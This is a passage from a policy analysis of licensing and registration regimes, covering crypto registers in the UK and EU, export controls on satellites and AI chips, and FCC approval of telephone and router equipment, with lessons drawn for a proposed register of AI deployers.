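Britain's crypto registration scheme works as a licence, because the FCA can refuse firms whose controls against money laundering it finds inadequate. The FCA began supervising those controls in January 2020, and by mid-2022 it had received 273 applications, including 106 from firms it was letting trade temporarily. The FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022) lists 35 approvals and 139 withdrawals. Firms that expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw first, so counting only formal rejections would make the scheme look far more open than it was.

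The FCA's later figures show 367 applications and 50 registrations by February 2025. Digital Money Box's *UK Watchdog Ramps Up Pace Of Crypto Approvals After Complaints* put the acceptance rate since April 2025 at 45 per cent, up from less than 15 per cent over the previous five years. The five firms approved since April included BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and the bank Standard Chartered. This is a very small sample, but both had large compliance departments that a start-up would have to build.

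The FCA approved 13 firms and rejected one in the year to April 2026, according to City AM, but applications fell to 22, from 46 in the year to April 2023. Brett Hillis of Reed Smith, the lawyer who obtained the data, thinks firms increasingly know what the regulator will not accept and don't apply. A rising approval rate can therefore coincide with less interest in entering. Anyone evaluating a register of deployers needs to count the firms that never filed, which is difficult, or at least track how many file each year.

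Finance Magnates' *UK crypto registration applications fall 51% over three years* gives an average wait of 459 days over three years, while City AM reports 311 days in 2024 and 295 in 2026. Even 295 days is longer than the lead closed models have over open-weight ones on hacking tests.

Britain is replacing the register with a fuller licence, which takes effect on 25 October 2027. It covers activities such as running a trading platform and safeguarding customers' crypto (FCA, 2026). Firms can apply between 30 September 2026 and 28 February 2027. Firms that apply in time may keep operating after the start date until the FCA decides, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. This protects customers from a sudden closure, but a new firm that applies later has no such right.

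### Crypto firms in the EU before and after July 2026

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) replaced differing national registers with one licence. Some of the old registers were very easy to join. The news site DL News reported that a firm in Czechia could notify the authorities for about €40, and that registration in Poland took two weeks and cost less than €150.

Under MiCA, the EU's crypto-asset regulation, a firm needs authorisation from one national regulator and can then serve the whole EU. Existing firms got a transitional period, which ended on 1 July 2026 at the latest. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), only firms that had been operating lawfully before 30 December 2024 could use it. Those firms could therefore trade for up to 18 months without the authorisation that newcomers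 needed from the first day, although they too eventually had to get it.

TRM Labs' *EU VASPs After MiCA* found that 281 of 1,343 operating crypto firms, about one in five, had a licence when the period closed. TRM sells tools for tracing crypto payments, and it counted firms whose services it could observe. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit the market* (2026) had reported a similar share in May. Coincub's *Europe Crypto Report 2026* (2026) describes a much bigger fall, from 3,167 firms to 183.

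The gap comes partly from the date, but mostly from what counted as a firm before the rule. Poland's register listed more than 1,800 names, but TRM found only 241 offering crypto services. DL News reported that Czechia had 9,372 entries, about 83 per cent of them individuals. Many of the entries that disappeared belonged to people or firms that had never competed with anyone. Estonia's register fell similarly before MiCA, from 1,300 entries to fewer than 300, after a 2022 deadline to meet stricter rules. Registers that are cheap to join and never checked fill up with inactive names, so a register of deployers should require firms to confirm their entries periodically.

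The 281 firms that remained look different from the 1,062 that did not get a licence:

- Financial institutions and investment firms make up 46 per cent of the authorised group and 16 per cent of the others.
- Exchanges make up 29 per cent of the authorised group and 42 per cent of the others.
- Coincub names Binance, Bybit, OKX, Crypto.com and Revolut as central to the new market. Most of these started outside the EU, so MiCA did not simply protect European incumbents.

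This change in the number and type of firms doesn't show how much more concentrated sales became. If the departing firms were mostly tiny, the HHI could have changed very little. However, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA, 2026) expects activity to become concentrated in fewer firms as customers move.

TRM rated 12 per cent of unauthorised firms as high or severe risk, against 2 per cent of authorised ones, which suggests that the licence kept out riskier firms. The unauthorised group included HTX, an exchange under sanctions, and Huione Pay, a payment firm that the United States had singled out over money laundering. Both had held national registrations, which shows how little screening the old registers involved. However, TRM could rate only 90 authorised and 244 unauthorised firms, and the ratings are its own.

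The two groups differed less in their flows of money. Unauthorised firms sent 0.09 per cent of their volume directly to illicit or high-risk counterparties, and authorised firms 0.07 per cent. Half of the unauthorised firms sent them nothing measurable, while a few sent between 1 and 12 per cent. So MiCA excluded a small group of bad firms along with many that appear harmless. A regulator that could identify the bad firms could have acted against them directly, with much less harm to competition, but it would first have needed reliable data on every firm.

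These figures describe firms' records before the deadline. They can't show whether fraud has fallen since, because customers of a closed firm may have moved to a licensed one or to an offshore site. ESMA (2026) told clients to look up their provider in its public register, which they can do without judging the firm's controls, and to move their assets if the provider wasn't listed.

### Fifty licences or one

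An American firm that sends money for customers needs a licence in every state where it operates except Montana. Each state sets its own fees and financial conditions, and the firm must also register federally. If each licence cost $20,000 a year in fees, audits and staff time (an invented figure), forty-nine would cost $980,000, and a firm with a 10 per cent profit margin would need $9.8 million in sales to cover them. In the EU, a payment or crypto firm can use a single licence in every member state, which is called "passporting".

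The cost of duplicated licences falls on newcomers that want to grow across state lines, and it protects the national firms that have already paid. A small company that serves a single state pays only $20,000, and the requirement shields it from firms elsewhere. AI deployers mostly sell online, so they would face the full set of state rules almost at once. Many states now share the review of applications, which reduces the repetition but leaves each state the right to decide.

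Passporting kept much of the European market open despite the fall in the number of firms. Coincub estimates that the surviving firms preserved about 86 per cent of market access. TRM found 37 licensed firms operating in Italy, where the national regulator had authorised nine, and 34 in Spain, where the regulator had authorised 12.

A portable licence also lets firms choose their regulator, so the weakest authority can set the standard for everyone. Malta authorised 20 firms and Cyprus 19, each more than twice as many as Italy. In 2025 ESMA reviewed Malta's handling of one application and concluded that its regulator should have been more thorough. But TRM found no correlation across 23 countries between the number of licences a regulator issued and its firms' exposure to illicit money. This is somewhat reassuring, though the effects of lax supervision might take years to appear in a firm's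 record.

### Small advisers under a different supervisor

How well a supervisor is staffed can matter even when the rules stay the same. In the United States, firms that give paid investment advice register with either the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, depending on how much money they manage. In 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to the states, without changing advisers' legal duty to put clients first.

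*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared 2,089 firms that changed regulator with 4,683 that did not, all managing less than $1 billion. In an average year, about 1.07 per cent of individual advisers received a client complaint. After the change, the rate at the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 per cent of that average. Complaints were falling across the industry as the financial crisis receded, so this relative increase does not mean that total complaints rose.

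More complaints could also mean that states were better at finding misconduct. Reuter (2018) raised this possibility in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, along with the possibility that the change affected how often innocent advisers drew complaints. But Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had fewer staff per adviser, lower salaries and slower budget growth, and at firms far from the regulator's office. If better detection explained the increase, complaints should have risen most where regulators had more resources and were closer to the firms.

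The midsize firms in New York and Wyoming, which stayed with the SEC, did not see the same rise. Firms that grew enough to return to the SEC had fewer complaints afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the change also left the SEC with fewer small firms to watch, which may have improved its supervision of the rest. Some of the gap could therefore come from better conduct at the firms that stayed.

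The damage was small in absolute terms. The firms that moved employed about 5,800 advisers in an average year, so the estimate amounts to roughly 20 more advisers a year with a complaint against them. The average settlement was about $94,000. But the increase came mainly from firms with less sophisticated clients, who may often miss poor advice or not know how to complain.

Officials had discussed the small firms' filing costs but paid little attention to the states' capacity to supervise them. A register of deployers could repeat this mistake by sending small firms to an office with few technical staff. The study tests weaker supervision, not an exemption from the rules, but it suggests that small firms' conduct depends on whether someone checks it.

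### Supervised testing and access to funding

A regulatory *sandbox* lets a firm try a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches. The FCA opened the first one in 2016 and admitted firms in groups. More than fifty countries now have them. According to the theory in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, investors struggle to judge a young financial firm with a new product, and uncertainty about the rules makes this harder.

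Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms that entered the British sandbox raised 15 per cent more capital afterwards. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent, so a firm with a 10 per cent chance would then have a 15 per cent chance. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

Selection makes the sandbox's effect on funding hard to isolate, because the FCA chose firms with promising ideas that were ready to test, and these might have raised money anyway. Firms entered at different times, so Cornelli and colleagues could compare those already inside with those that had not yet entered, which removes much of the lasting difference between sandbox firms and ordinary ones. This comparison is less able to rule out an effect of timing. A founder may apply just when the product is ready and investors are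 already interested, in which case funding would rise after entry even if the sandbox did nothing.

A place in the sandbox may also act as a seal of approval that draws money away from equally good firms outside. That would help the chosen newcomers without increasing competition overall. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found benefits beyond the participating firms, which is evidence against this worry.

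The funding result is more useful for deployers because it suggests that contact with a regulator can help a small firm as well as cost it money. For banks and crypto firms, the regulator was mostly a hurdle to clear before opening. The sandbox gave firms limited permission early on and a record they could show investors.

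## Export licences: evidence from trade and company data

An export licence usually covers one sale or one set of customers, whereas a financial licence covers whatever the firm does from then on. Officials decide on an export licence based on the product, its destination, who will use it and for what.

### Deciding on a sale

Whether an American export needs a licence depends first on the item. The State Department keeps a list of arms, and the Commerce Department keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The reasons for controlling an item determine which destinations require a licence. The recipient can also make a licence necessary. Commerce's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence, and officials refuse most applications. The intended use can too, for example if the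 goods would go into a missile programme.

An American firm that makes an ordinary part for commercial satellites can usually ship it to a satellite maker in Japan without a licence. The firm has to apply for a licence to ship the part to a buyer in Brazil, and officials decide case by case. They will refuse a licence for China.

The Japanese sale relies on the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) licence exception. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that STA is conditional. The parties must confirm that the item, destination, end user and end use all qualify, and must meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions. Another exception covers small shipments, up to $1,500 for most satellite parts. That limit depends on the value of the sale, so a firm gains no advantage under it by staying small.

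Officials can also vet a buyer once and then let it receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. This *trusted-party status* saves both sides a great deal of work. Buyers that get it first also gain a head start, because they can order while their competitors wait for licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013), the Commerce Department's export office, told companies in a handout that only a small percentage of products need a licence, but that the exporter has to work out which ones. A mistake can lead to fines or prison, so some firms give up sales that are probably legal. In the bureau's survey of 3,780 organisations for its *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), one large company recalled refusing to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier, although the customer said the parts were not controlled.

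### A register of arms makers

American arms makers must register with the State Department even if they export nothing. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require any business that makes an item on the arms list to file its details and pay a yearly fee, which has been at least $3,000 since January 2025. The minimum is about a third of the flat fee the FDA charges each device factory.

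An arms maker must register before it can apply for an export licence. Registration shows the government who makes arms and where, but it gives the firm no right to export. A register of AI deployers could work the same way, with every deployer required to file and permission needed only for risky transactions.

### American satellites under arms rules

In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from the arms list to the Commerce list to reduce paperwork. Around the same time, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built Intelsat satellite failed at launch. Engineers from two American firms, Loral and Hughes, helped review the failure, and a Defense Department investigation concluded that their work had probably helped China find the fault in its rocket. Congress responded by putting satellites and their parts back under the arms rules in 1999.

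The American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, and companies blamed the rules. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a government survey of 202 company units, they estimated that ITAR had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

Officials denied fewer than 1 per cent of ITAR applications in those years, and companies attributed the lost sales mainly to slow processing. Officials took more than three months on average to approve agreements to give a foreign customer technical help. As with the British crypto register, the number of refusals is a poor guide to how much the scheme restricted firms.

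In May 2014 the government moved many commercial satellites and related items back to the Commerce list, according to the Office of Space Commerce. Sixteen technologies with critical military uses stayed under ITAR. Applying for a Commerce licence is free, and the licence lasts four years. A firm can apply before it has an order, so it no longer has to ask a customer to commit and then wait.

### Other reasons for the lost share

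ITAR was probably not the only cause of the fall. The Air Force study also found that demand for satellites and launches had declined, and companies named foreign governments' preference for their own suppliers as the second-largest barrier abroad, after export controls.

The effects of European subsidies are harder to separate from those of the export rules. Some American companies claimed that the European Space Agency had told European firms to find non-American suppliers, and the agency also paid for the development of competing products. Europe might have wanted its own satellite industry even without the rules. But paying for European parts was easier to justify when American ones seemed unreliable.

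Measuring from the late 1990s also exaggerates the fall, because American companies were then building two large constellations of low-orbit satellites, Iridium and Globalstar, which made their share unusually high. The Air Force study found that the American share had dropped by 20 per cent since 1999 for all commercial communications satellites, but by only 10 per cent for those in geostationary orbit, the high orbit most television satellites use. The second figure excludes the constellations, so it is probably closer to the combined effect of ITAR and European competition.

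Nobody has a clean comparison group for this case. The rules covered every American satellite maker at once, and the European makers are a poor comparison because they gained the orders American firms lost.

Companies' own figures have the same weakness as banks' estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost them, because the companies wanted lighter rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security also had a stake in the reform when it published its survey in 2014, because the reform would give it control of satellite exports.

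### Licensing cost by firm size

The 2007 study found that complying with export rules cost the space industry about $49 million a year and that the burden was "significantly higher" for smaller suppliers further down the chain. Firms also lost $588 million a year in sales. If their profit margin was 10 per cent, they lost about $59 million in profit, an amount similar to their compliance costs.

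In the 2014 survey, only 18 per cent of organisations with annual sales below $10 million had exported space products under the system between 2009 and 2012, compared with 47 per cent of the largest. Many of the other small organisations may have had nothing to sell abroad. But small firms often leave licensing to their larger customers, and can then reach foreign buyers only through them. A small AI deployer operating under a large provider's registration would depend on that provider in much the same way.

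Some firms gave up on exporting. Of the 514 respondents who reported some harm from export controls, 118 did not use the system at the time, and the bureau thought bad experiences had deterred some of them. A small company wrote that "the complexity of understanding ITAR regulations exceeds the potential value of the opportunities." This is the fixed-cost problem from the free-entry model, except that the firm loses one market and stays in business.

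Larger firms lost more money in absolute terms. Just over a third of the 995 users reported lost sales. Most of these reported losing less than $2 million in sales over four years, while two organisations reported losing more than $100 million. The survey did not collect compliance costs as a share of sales, so it cannot show how steeply the burden rises as firms get smaller.

### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

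*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence on sellers. It examines what happened to American companies after Commerce put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. Commerce listed them at many different dates, which allowed the same kind of comparison as in the British sandbox study.

They collected the names by hand and matched them to a commercial database of suppliers and customers. For each round of listings, they followed the affected suppliers from three years before to three years after. The comparison firms were in the same industry and size group and also sold to China, but had no listed customers at the time. Tariffs and other general trouble with China should therefore have affected both groups.

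| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Share price, over 20 days | 2.5% lower than expected |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

The share price result covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

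The affected suppliers did not replace the lost customers within three years, either at home or in allied countries. They also withdrew from Chinese customers that Commerce had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships than comparable firms did, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese companies. One likely reason is that an exporter can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed firm. After GDPR, websites similarly dropped small suppliers that might have got them fined. A deployer that was held responsible for its customers' misuse might also refuse whole groups of customers, most of them harmless.

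The study has two limits as evidence for a register. A 2.5 per cent fall worth $857 million implies an average market value of around $34 billion, so the companies are mostly very large and the results don't show what happens to small exporters. Officials also usually refuse licences for listed customers, so the study measures the loss of a market rather than the cost of applying for licences, which would be much smaller.

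For the revenue and employment results, the researchers also left out 17 suppliers whose shares had fallen further at a later listing of the same customer. Choosing firms by their losses could inflate the estimates, but the researchers report similar but noisier results when they include those firms.

### The chip rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, often called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the strongest closed AI models. Several routes removed the need for case-by-case review.

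The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800.

- Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence.
- Elsewhere, outside countries under an arms embargo, any buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. As JD Supra explains, the buyer had to certify that it met the conditions and report reaching the ceiling, and shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more needed advance notice.
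- Data-centre operators from the United States or the allied countries could apply for universal trusted status, which covered their sites in most of the world. They could keep no more than 7 per cent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group.
- Other operators could apply for national trusted status, one country at a time, and buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

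The 7 per cent limit made universal status far more useful to the largest companies. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in one country, while a company with 20,000 could put only 1,400 there, fewer than the 1,700 that anyone could buy in a year under the quantity exemption, without any status. An operator needed more than about 24,000 chips in total for universal status to allow it more in a country than the exemption did in the first year. Small buyers could use the exemption and large ones could use universal status, but mid-sized operators had to seek national status separately in each country.

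These effects are predictions from the rule's text, because the rule was never put into practice. Most of its duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2026 a senior official told Congress that the government no longer planned a replacement for the whole framework.

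The current system is a set of narrower rules. On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also requires a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. Earlier, in June 2026, the government also used export powers against AI models, a case covered in the section on existing AI registers.

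This threshold is based on the risky service rather than the provider's size, which avoids much of the problem with sales thresholds. The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot escape it simply by spreading one service over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities, which suggests that some avoidance will remain.

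In January, Commerce published a rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). It requires the buyer to check who its remote users are and an independent laboratory to review every shipment. If a laboratory charges about the same for a shipment of any size, small orders will cost more per chip.

### Trusted status and the largest cloud companies

Two rules from 2026 give trusted buyers easier access to chips, but define those buyers differently. In July, Commerce published a list of organisations that may receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) names the American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries there. The other recipients are Emirati government agencies and two local AI companies, G42 and Core42.

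The local companies got weaker terms. Their approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define, and they may not use the STA exception, which is open to the eight American companies. They had also waited longer for chips. In late 2025, Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reported that Microsoft and Oracle had won approval before G42.

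Any other company in the country can ask to join the list. Morgan Lewis reports that officials will weigh each applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. That is a reasonable test of trust, but a newcomer has no track record. Until it joins the list, a smaller American cloud company needs a licence for chips that Microsoft can import without one.

The November rule is more open. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce considers smuggling likely. But it exempts buyers of any size headquartered in the United States, provided they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A small American operator can therefore expand into Malaysia on the same terms as Amazon, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence.

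The Emirati list directly favours the largest cloud companies, and the November rule favours American companies over local ones. Officials have a security reason for both, since a company with its headquarters and assets in the United States is easier to inspect and punish. Both rules are too new for any effect on market shares to be visible, and the largest companies would have bought most of the chips anyway. For a register of deployers, a published standard that any firm can meet would be less likely to entrench incumbents than a list of approved names.

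### Where the buyers went

Buyers cut off by American controls found other sellers to a considerable extent. Chinese firms on the control lists lost American suppliers but replaced them with about as many Chinese ones. Foreign companies that already sold to these firms also gained revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Their profits rose too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

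Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print microchips. Chinese firms bought more of its machines for several years, until the Dutch government also restricted their export. The researchers measured business relationships and revenue, but not the quality of what the Chinese firms received. A customer that replaces an American part with a worse one has still lost some capability, so these results do not show that the controls failed.

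One of the researchers, Marco Macchiavelli, argued in a debate that controls hurt American companies' profits. The reply in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepted the losses but argued that competitive position matters more, and that controls work only if they also close off foreign sources. The last point fits the finding on allied suppliers, since those were the ones the United States could most easily have persuaded to join.

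In the satellite industry, buyers could turn to European firms that advertised their products as "ITAR-free". In the 2014 survey, 128 organisations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors, and 19 had moved some production or research abroad. One very large company kept a full factory in France for its customers outside the United States. The fall in market share is an upper limit on how much business moved because of the rules, and the true amount was probably lower.

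*H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, a commentary by the think tank CEPA, similarly argues that tighter controls in the 1980s drove American machine tool makers out of business. That case is weaker because Japanese competitors had already taken much of the American market before 1987, when the public learned of the Toshiba machine sales to the Soviet Union that prompted the new controls.

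Customers of AI deployers could switch faster than any of these buyers. A satellite operator had to wait for a European firm to design a substitute, while a customer refused by a registered deployer could download an open-weight model the same day.

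## Telephones and routers: two case histories of equipment approval

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and internet equipment, mostly judges the product, whereas export officials judge a sale largely by its buyer. In 1975 the FCC set up a registration programme that took away the telephone monopoly's power to decide which telephones could connect to its network. In 2026 it stopped approving new foreign-made routers, the boxes that connect a household's devices to the internet, unless the maker wins an exemption.

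### Bell's connecting unit

The Bell System, a group of companies under AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network and barred customers from attaching anything it had not supplied. The ban applied to the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to a telephone line. Its makers challenged the ban under antitrust law, and the courts referred the question to the FCC. In 1968 the FCC ruled against Bell because the ban covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted this history in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

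The FCC let the telephone companies propose the new rule, and from 1969 they allowed outside devices only through a connecting unit that they supplied. The unit was meant to protect the network from faulty equipment, but it also made Bell the gatekeeper for its own competitors, much as AI companies are when they vet the users of their restricted capabilities. By 1974 there were nearly 100 kinds of connecting unit, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*.

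Having to rent a connecting unit mattered most for cheap devices. A company buying an office switchboard could absorb the extra cost fairly easily. But as a judge who otherwise sided with the telephone companies observed in 1977, a household had little reason to buy its own telephone and then rent a unit to connect it.

Some states tried to go further than Bell. Nebraska declared that any office switchboard connected to lines within the state was a telephone company and needed a state certificate, which would have taken a long time to get. North Carolina planned to ban outside equipment unless customers used it only for calls to other states. Hardly anyone could have met that condition, since about 97 per cent of calls stayed within one state. The FCC overrode such rules in 1974, and the courts upheld its decision.

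### The 1,523 trouble cases

Meanwhile, the FCC had been examining since June 1972 whether customers needed Bell's connecting unit. In April 1973 the association of state utility regulators and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment. They concluded that such equipment had clearly harmed telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and said nobody could demonstrate "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

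The FCC had the better argument. A count of faults means little without the number of devices in use and the fault rate of Bell's own telephones. If outside devices and Bell's devices both fail at a rate of 2 per cent a year, a large number of outside failures shows only that customers own many outside devices. The regulators also had to get their data from AT&T, which wanted the Carterfone decision reversed. But failing to find a difference does not prove that there was none, so the FCC still had reason to set technical standards.

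### What the 1975 programme required

In October 1975 the FCC announced that customers could connect registered equipment directly, without Bell's unit. Despite its name, the programme was a form of certification, because each product had to meet a technical standard. It had four important features:

- **Published criteria.** The procedures and technical specifications ran to 112 pages, so a maker could find out in advance what it had to do.
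- **Approval by model.** A maker registered a design once and could then sell any number of copies.
- **The same duty for Bell.** New telephone company equipment had to meet the same requirements as everyone else's.
- **A fallback.** Customers could still attach an unregistered device through a connecting unit.

Bell's duty to register its own equipment was the least obvious of these. That equipment had been on the network for about a century, and the dissenting judge saw no safety reason to register it. The FCC imposed the duty to protect competition, because if only some sellers had to register, the others could use the registration and complaint procedures against them.

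In practice Bell got easier terms for its existing products, because the FCC exempted almost all of the equipment that telephone companies already used. In the free-entry model, excusing existing firms from a cost that newcomers must pay entrenches them. Bell gained this advantage only on products it had already developed, because each new model had to meet the standard.

Approval by model leaves a fixed cost for each design. One independent manufacturer estimated that redesigning its equipment could cost $500,000, which is $5 per device if it sells 100,000 and $500 if it sells 1,000. The option of using a connecting unit instead limited this burden. If customers would pay $50 more (an invented figure) for a device that didn't need the connecting unit, a $500,000 redesign would pay for itself only above 10,000 sales. A maker with smaller sales could keep using the connecting unit instead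 of leaving the market.

The FCC also said it would restrict outside equipment where a telephone company showed that competition was causing it direct, substantial and immediate injury and was harming the public. This was an exemption for incumbents, but they had to prove that they met a stated test.

### The cost dispute and the 1977 ruling

Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. Bell first estimated that complying would cost it $350 million, a figure the FCC called unsupported. After the FCC simplified the rules and exempted existing equipment, Bell cut the estimate to $94 million for the first year. The court found that this second figure lacked a proper breakdown.

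Like the banks that estimated the cost of Dodd-Frank, Bell had a reason to exaggerate. But its objections led the FCC to remove expensive requirements, so the process worked reasonably well even if its numbers were unreliable.

In March 1977 the Fourth Circuit upheld the programme by two votes to one. It ruled that the FCC had authority over equipment used for both local and long-distance calls, and could reasonably conclude that the programme's benefits outweighed its costs. The court did not calculate those costs itself, but relied partly on the telephone companies' own claim that they sold connecting units at cost, in which case they would lose no profit when customers stopped needing the units.

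The dissenting judge, Widener, thought the FCC had failed to examine the evidence. Many states kept home telephone service cheap by charging businesses more for equipment, and the state regulators' association estimated that competition would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. Widener's complaint about procedure was fair, but the subsidy came from a hidden charge on business customers, and the majority pointed out that states could raise the money openly in other ways.

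The Supreme Court declined to hear the case about six months later, which removed the last legal obstacle. Customers had waited nine years after the Carterfone decision for the right to plug in a telephone without Bell's unit.

### Bell's falling share of switchboards

One history of the industry puts Bell's share of office switchboards at 100 per cent in 1968 and 45 per cent in 1980. A market researcher put it at 19.6 per cent in 1984. Bell's contribution to the HHI therefore fell from 10,000 points to 2,025 and then to about 384.

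The two sources may not be measuring the same thing:

- Other telephone companies served parts of the country, so the figure of 100 per cent probably refers only to Bell's own territory.
- Telephone companies bought much of their equipment from independent manufacturers. A count of switchboards that Bell supplied would therefore give a higher share than a count of those it made.
- AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in January 1984, and they could then sell other makers' switchboards. Some of the fall after 1980 could come from this change in what counted as Bell.
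- A share of new sales can fall much faster than a share of all switchboards in use, because offices keep a switchboard for years.

These differences make the size of the fall after 1980 uncertain, but both sources agree that Bell lost most of the market.

The registration programme's contribution to this fall is harder to determine. Customers could not connect registered equipment directly for the first nine of the twelve years between 1968 and 1980. If Bell's share had fallen at a steady rate, it would already have been about 59 per cent in 1977, leaving only 14 points of the fall for the next three years. Without a figure for 1977, we don't know whether the fall was steady. The telephone companies gave the court no evidence of lost equipment sales up to then, which suggests a later and steeper fall. But in a growing market, Bell's sales could have held up while its share dropped.

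Other changes helped Bell's competitors in the same years. Rolm and Northern Telecom brought out computerised digital switchboards in 1975, while Bell did not have a fully digital model until the early 1980s. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974, and private suits followed, which gave Bell reason to be careful about obstructing competitors. The settlement of the government's case led to AT&T's breakup in 1984.

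Registration probably mattered more for ordinary telephones, where the connecting unit was expensive relative to the device. The share figures cover switchboards, for which it probably mattered least. They are consistent with the programme having opened the market, but they would look much the same if the Carterfone decision and better technology were the main causes.

### The 2026 router rule

Until March 2026, almost any maker could sell a router in the United States if the model met the FCC's technical rules for radio equipment. The main exceptions were a few Chinese firms, such as Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment the FCC had refused to authorise since 2022. On 23 March the FCC (2026) put every consumer router "produced in a foreign country" on its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider too risky. Production includes any major stage of making the device, including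 design, so a router that an American company designs in California and assembles in Vietnam counts as foreign. Hively (2026) found that no consumer Wi-Fi router is made entirely in the United States, so the rule left shoppers without a fully domestic option.

The rule stops new models from getting the FCC authorisation they need for sale. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops could keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and owners could keep using theirs. The FCC had no choice about the listing, because the law requires it to follow the security agencies' findings.

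Those agencies gave two reasons. First, most American homes and businesses rely on foreign-made routers, so another country could cut off the supply. Second, state-backed hackers had used routers to reach American communications, energy, transport and water systems in the campaigns known as Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon. Other attackers had joined thousands of hacked routers into networks that hid where their attacks came from.

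The hacking evidence has the same gap as the 1,523 trouble cases. Nearly all consumer routers are foreign-made, so nearly all hacked consumer routers would be too, whether or not foreign production makes them easier to hack. The Justice Department said in January 2024 that most of the routers in one Volt Typhoon network were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Both companies are American. A specialist quoted by Computer Weekly also pointed to the millions of old, rarely updated routers already in homes, which the rule leaves in place.

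The argument about dependence is stronger because it holds even if foreign routers are no worse than domestic ones. But a government can reduce dependence only by getting someone to build factories, which explains much of what it asks of applicants.

### How a maker gets an exemption

A maker can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a *conditional approval*, which lets the FCC authorise its new models. It has to disclose:

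1. its full ownership, including anyone holding 5 per cent or more, the nationality of its directors, and any foreign government influence;
2. every component in the router and where it comes from, along with the origin of the software and who is responsible for updating it;
3. why it makes the router abroad, and a dated plan to start or expand production in the United States, with planned investment and a progress report every quarter.

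An approval lasts for up to 18 months. The departments may ask for more information, and their decisions are final unless they choose to change them. The published guidance does not require security test results or set a pass mark for any disclosure, so a maker can learn from it what to file but not how much American investment is enough.

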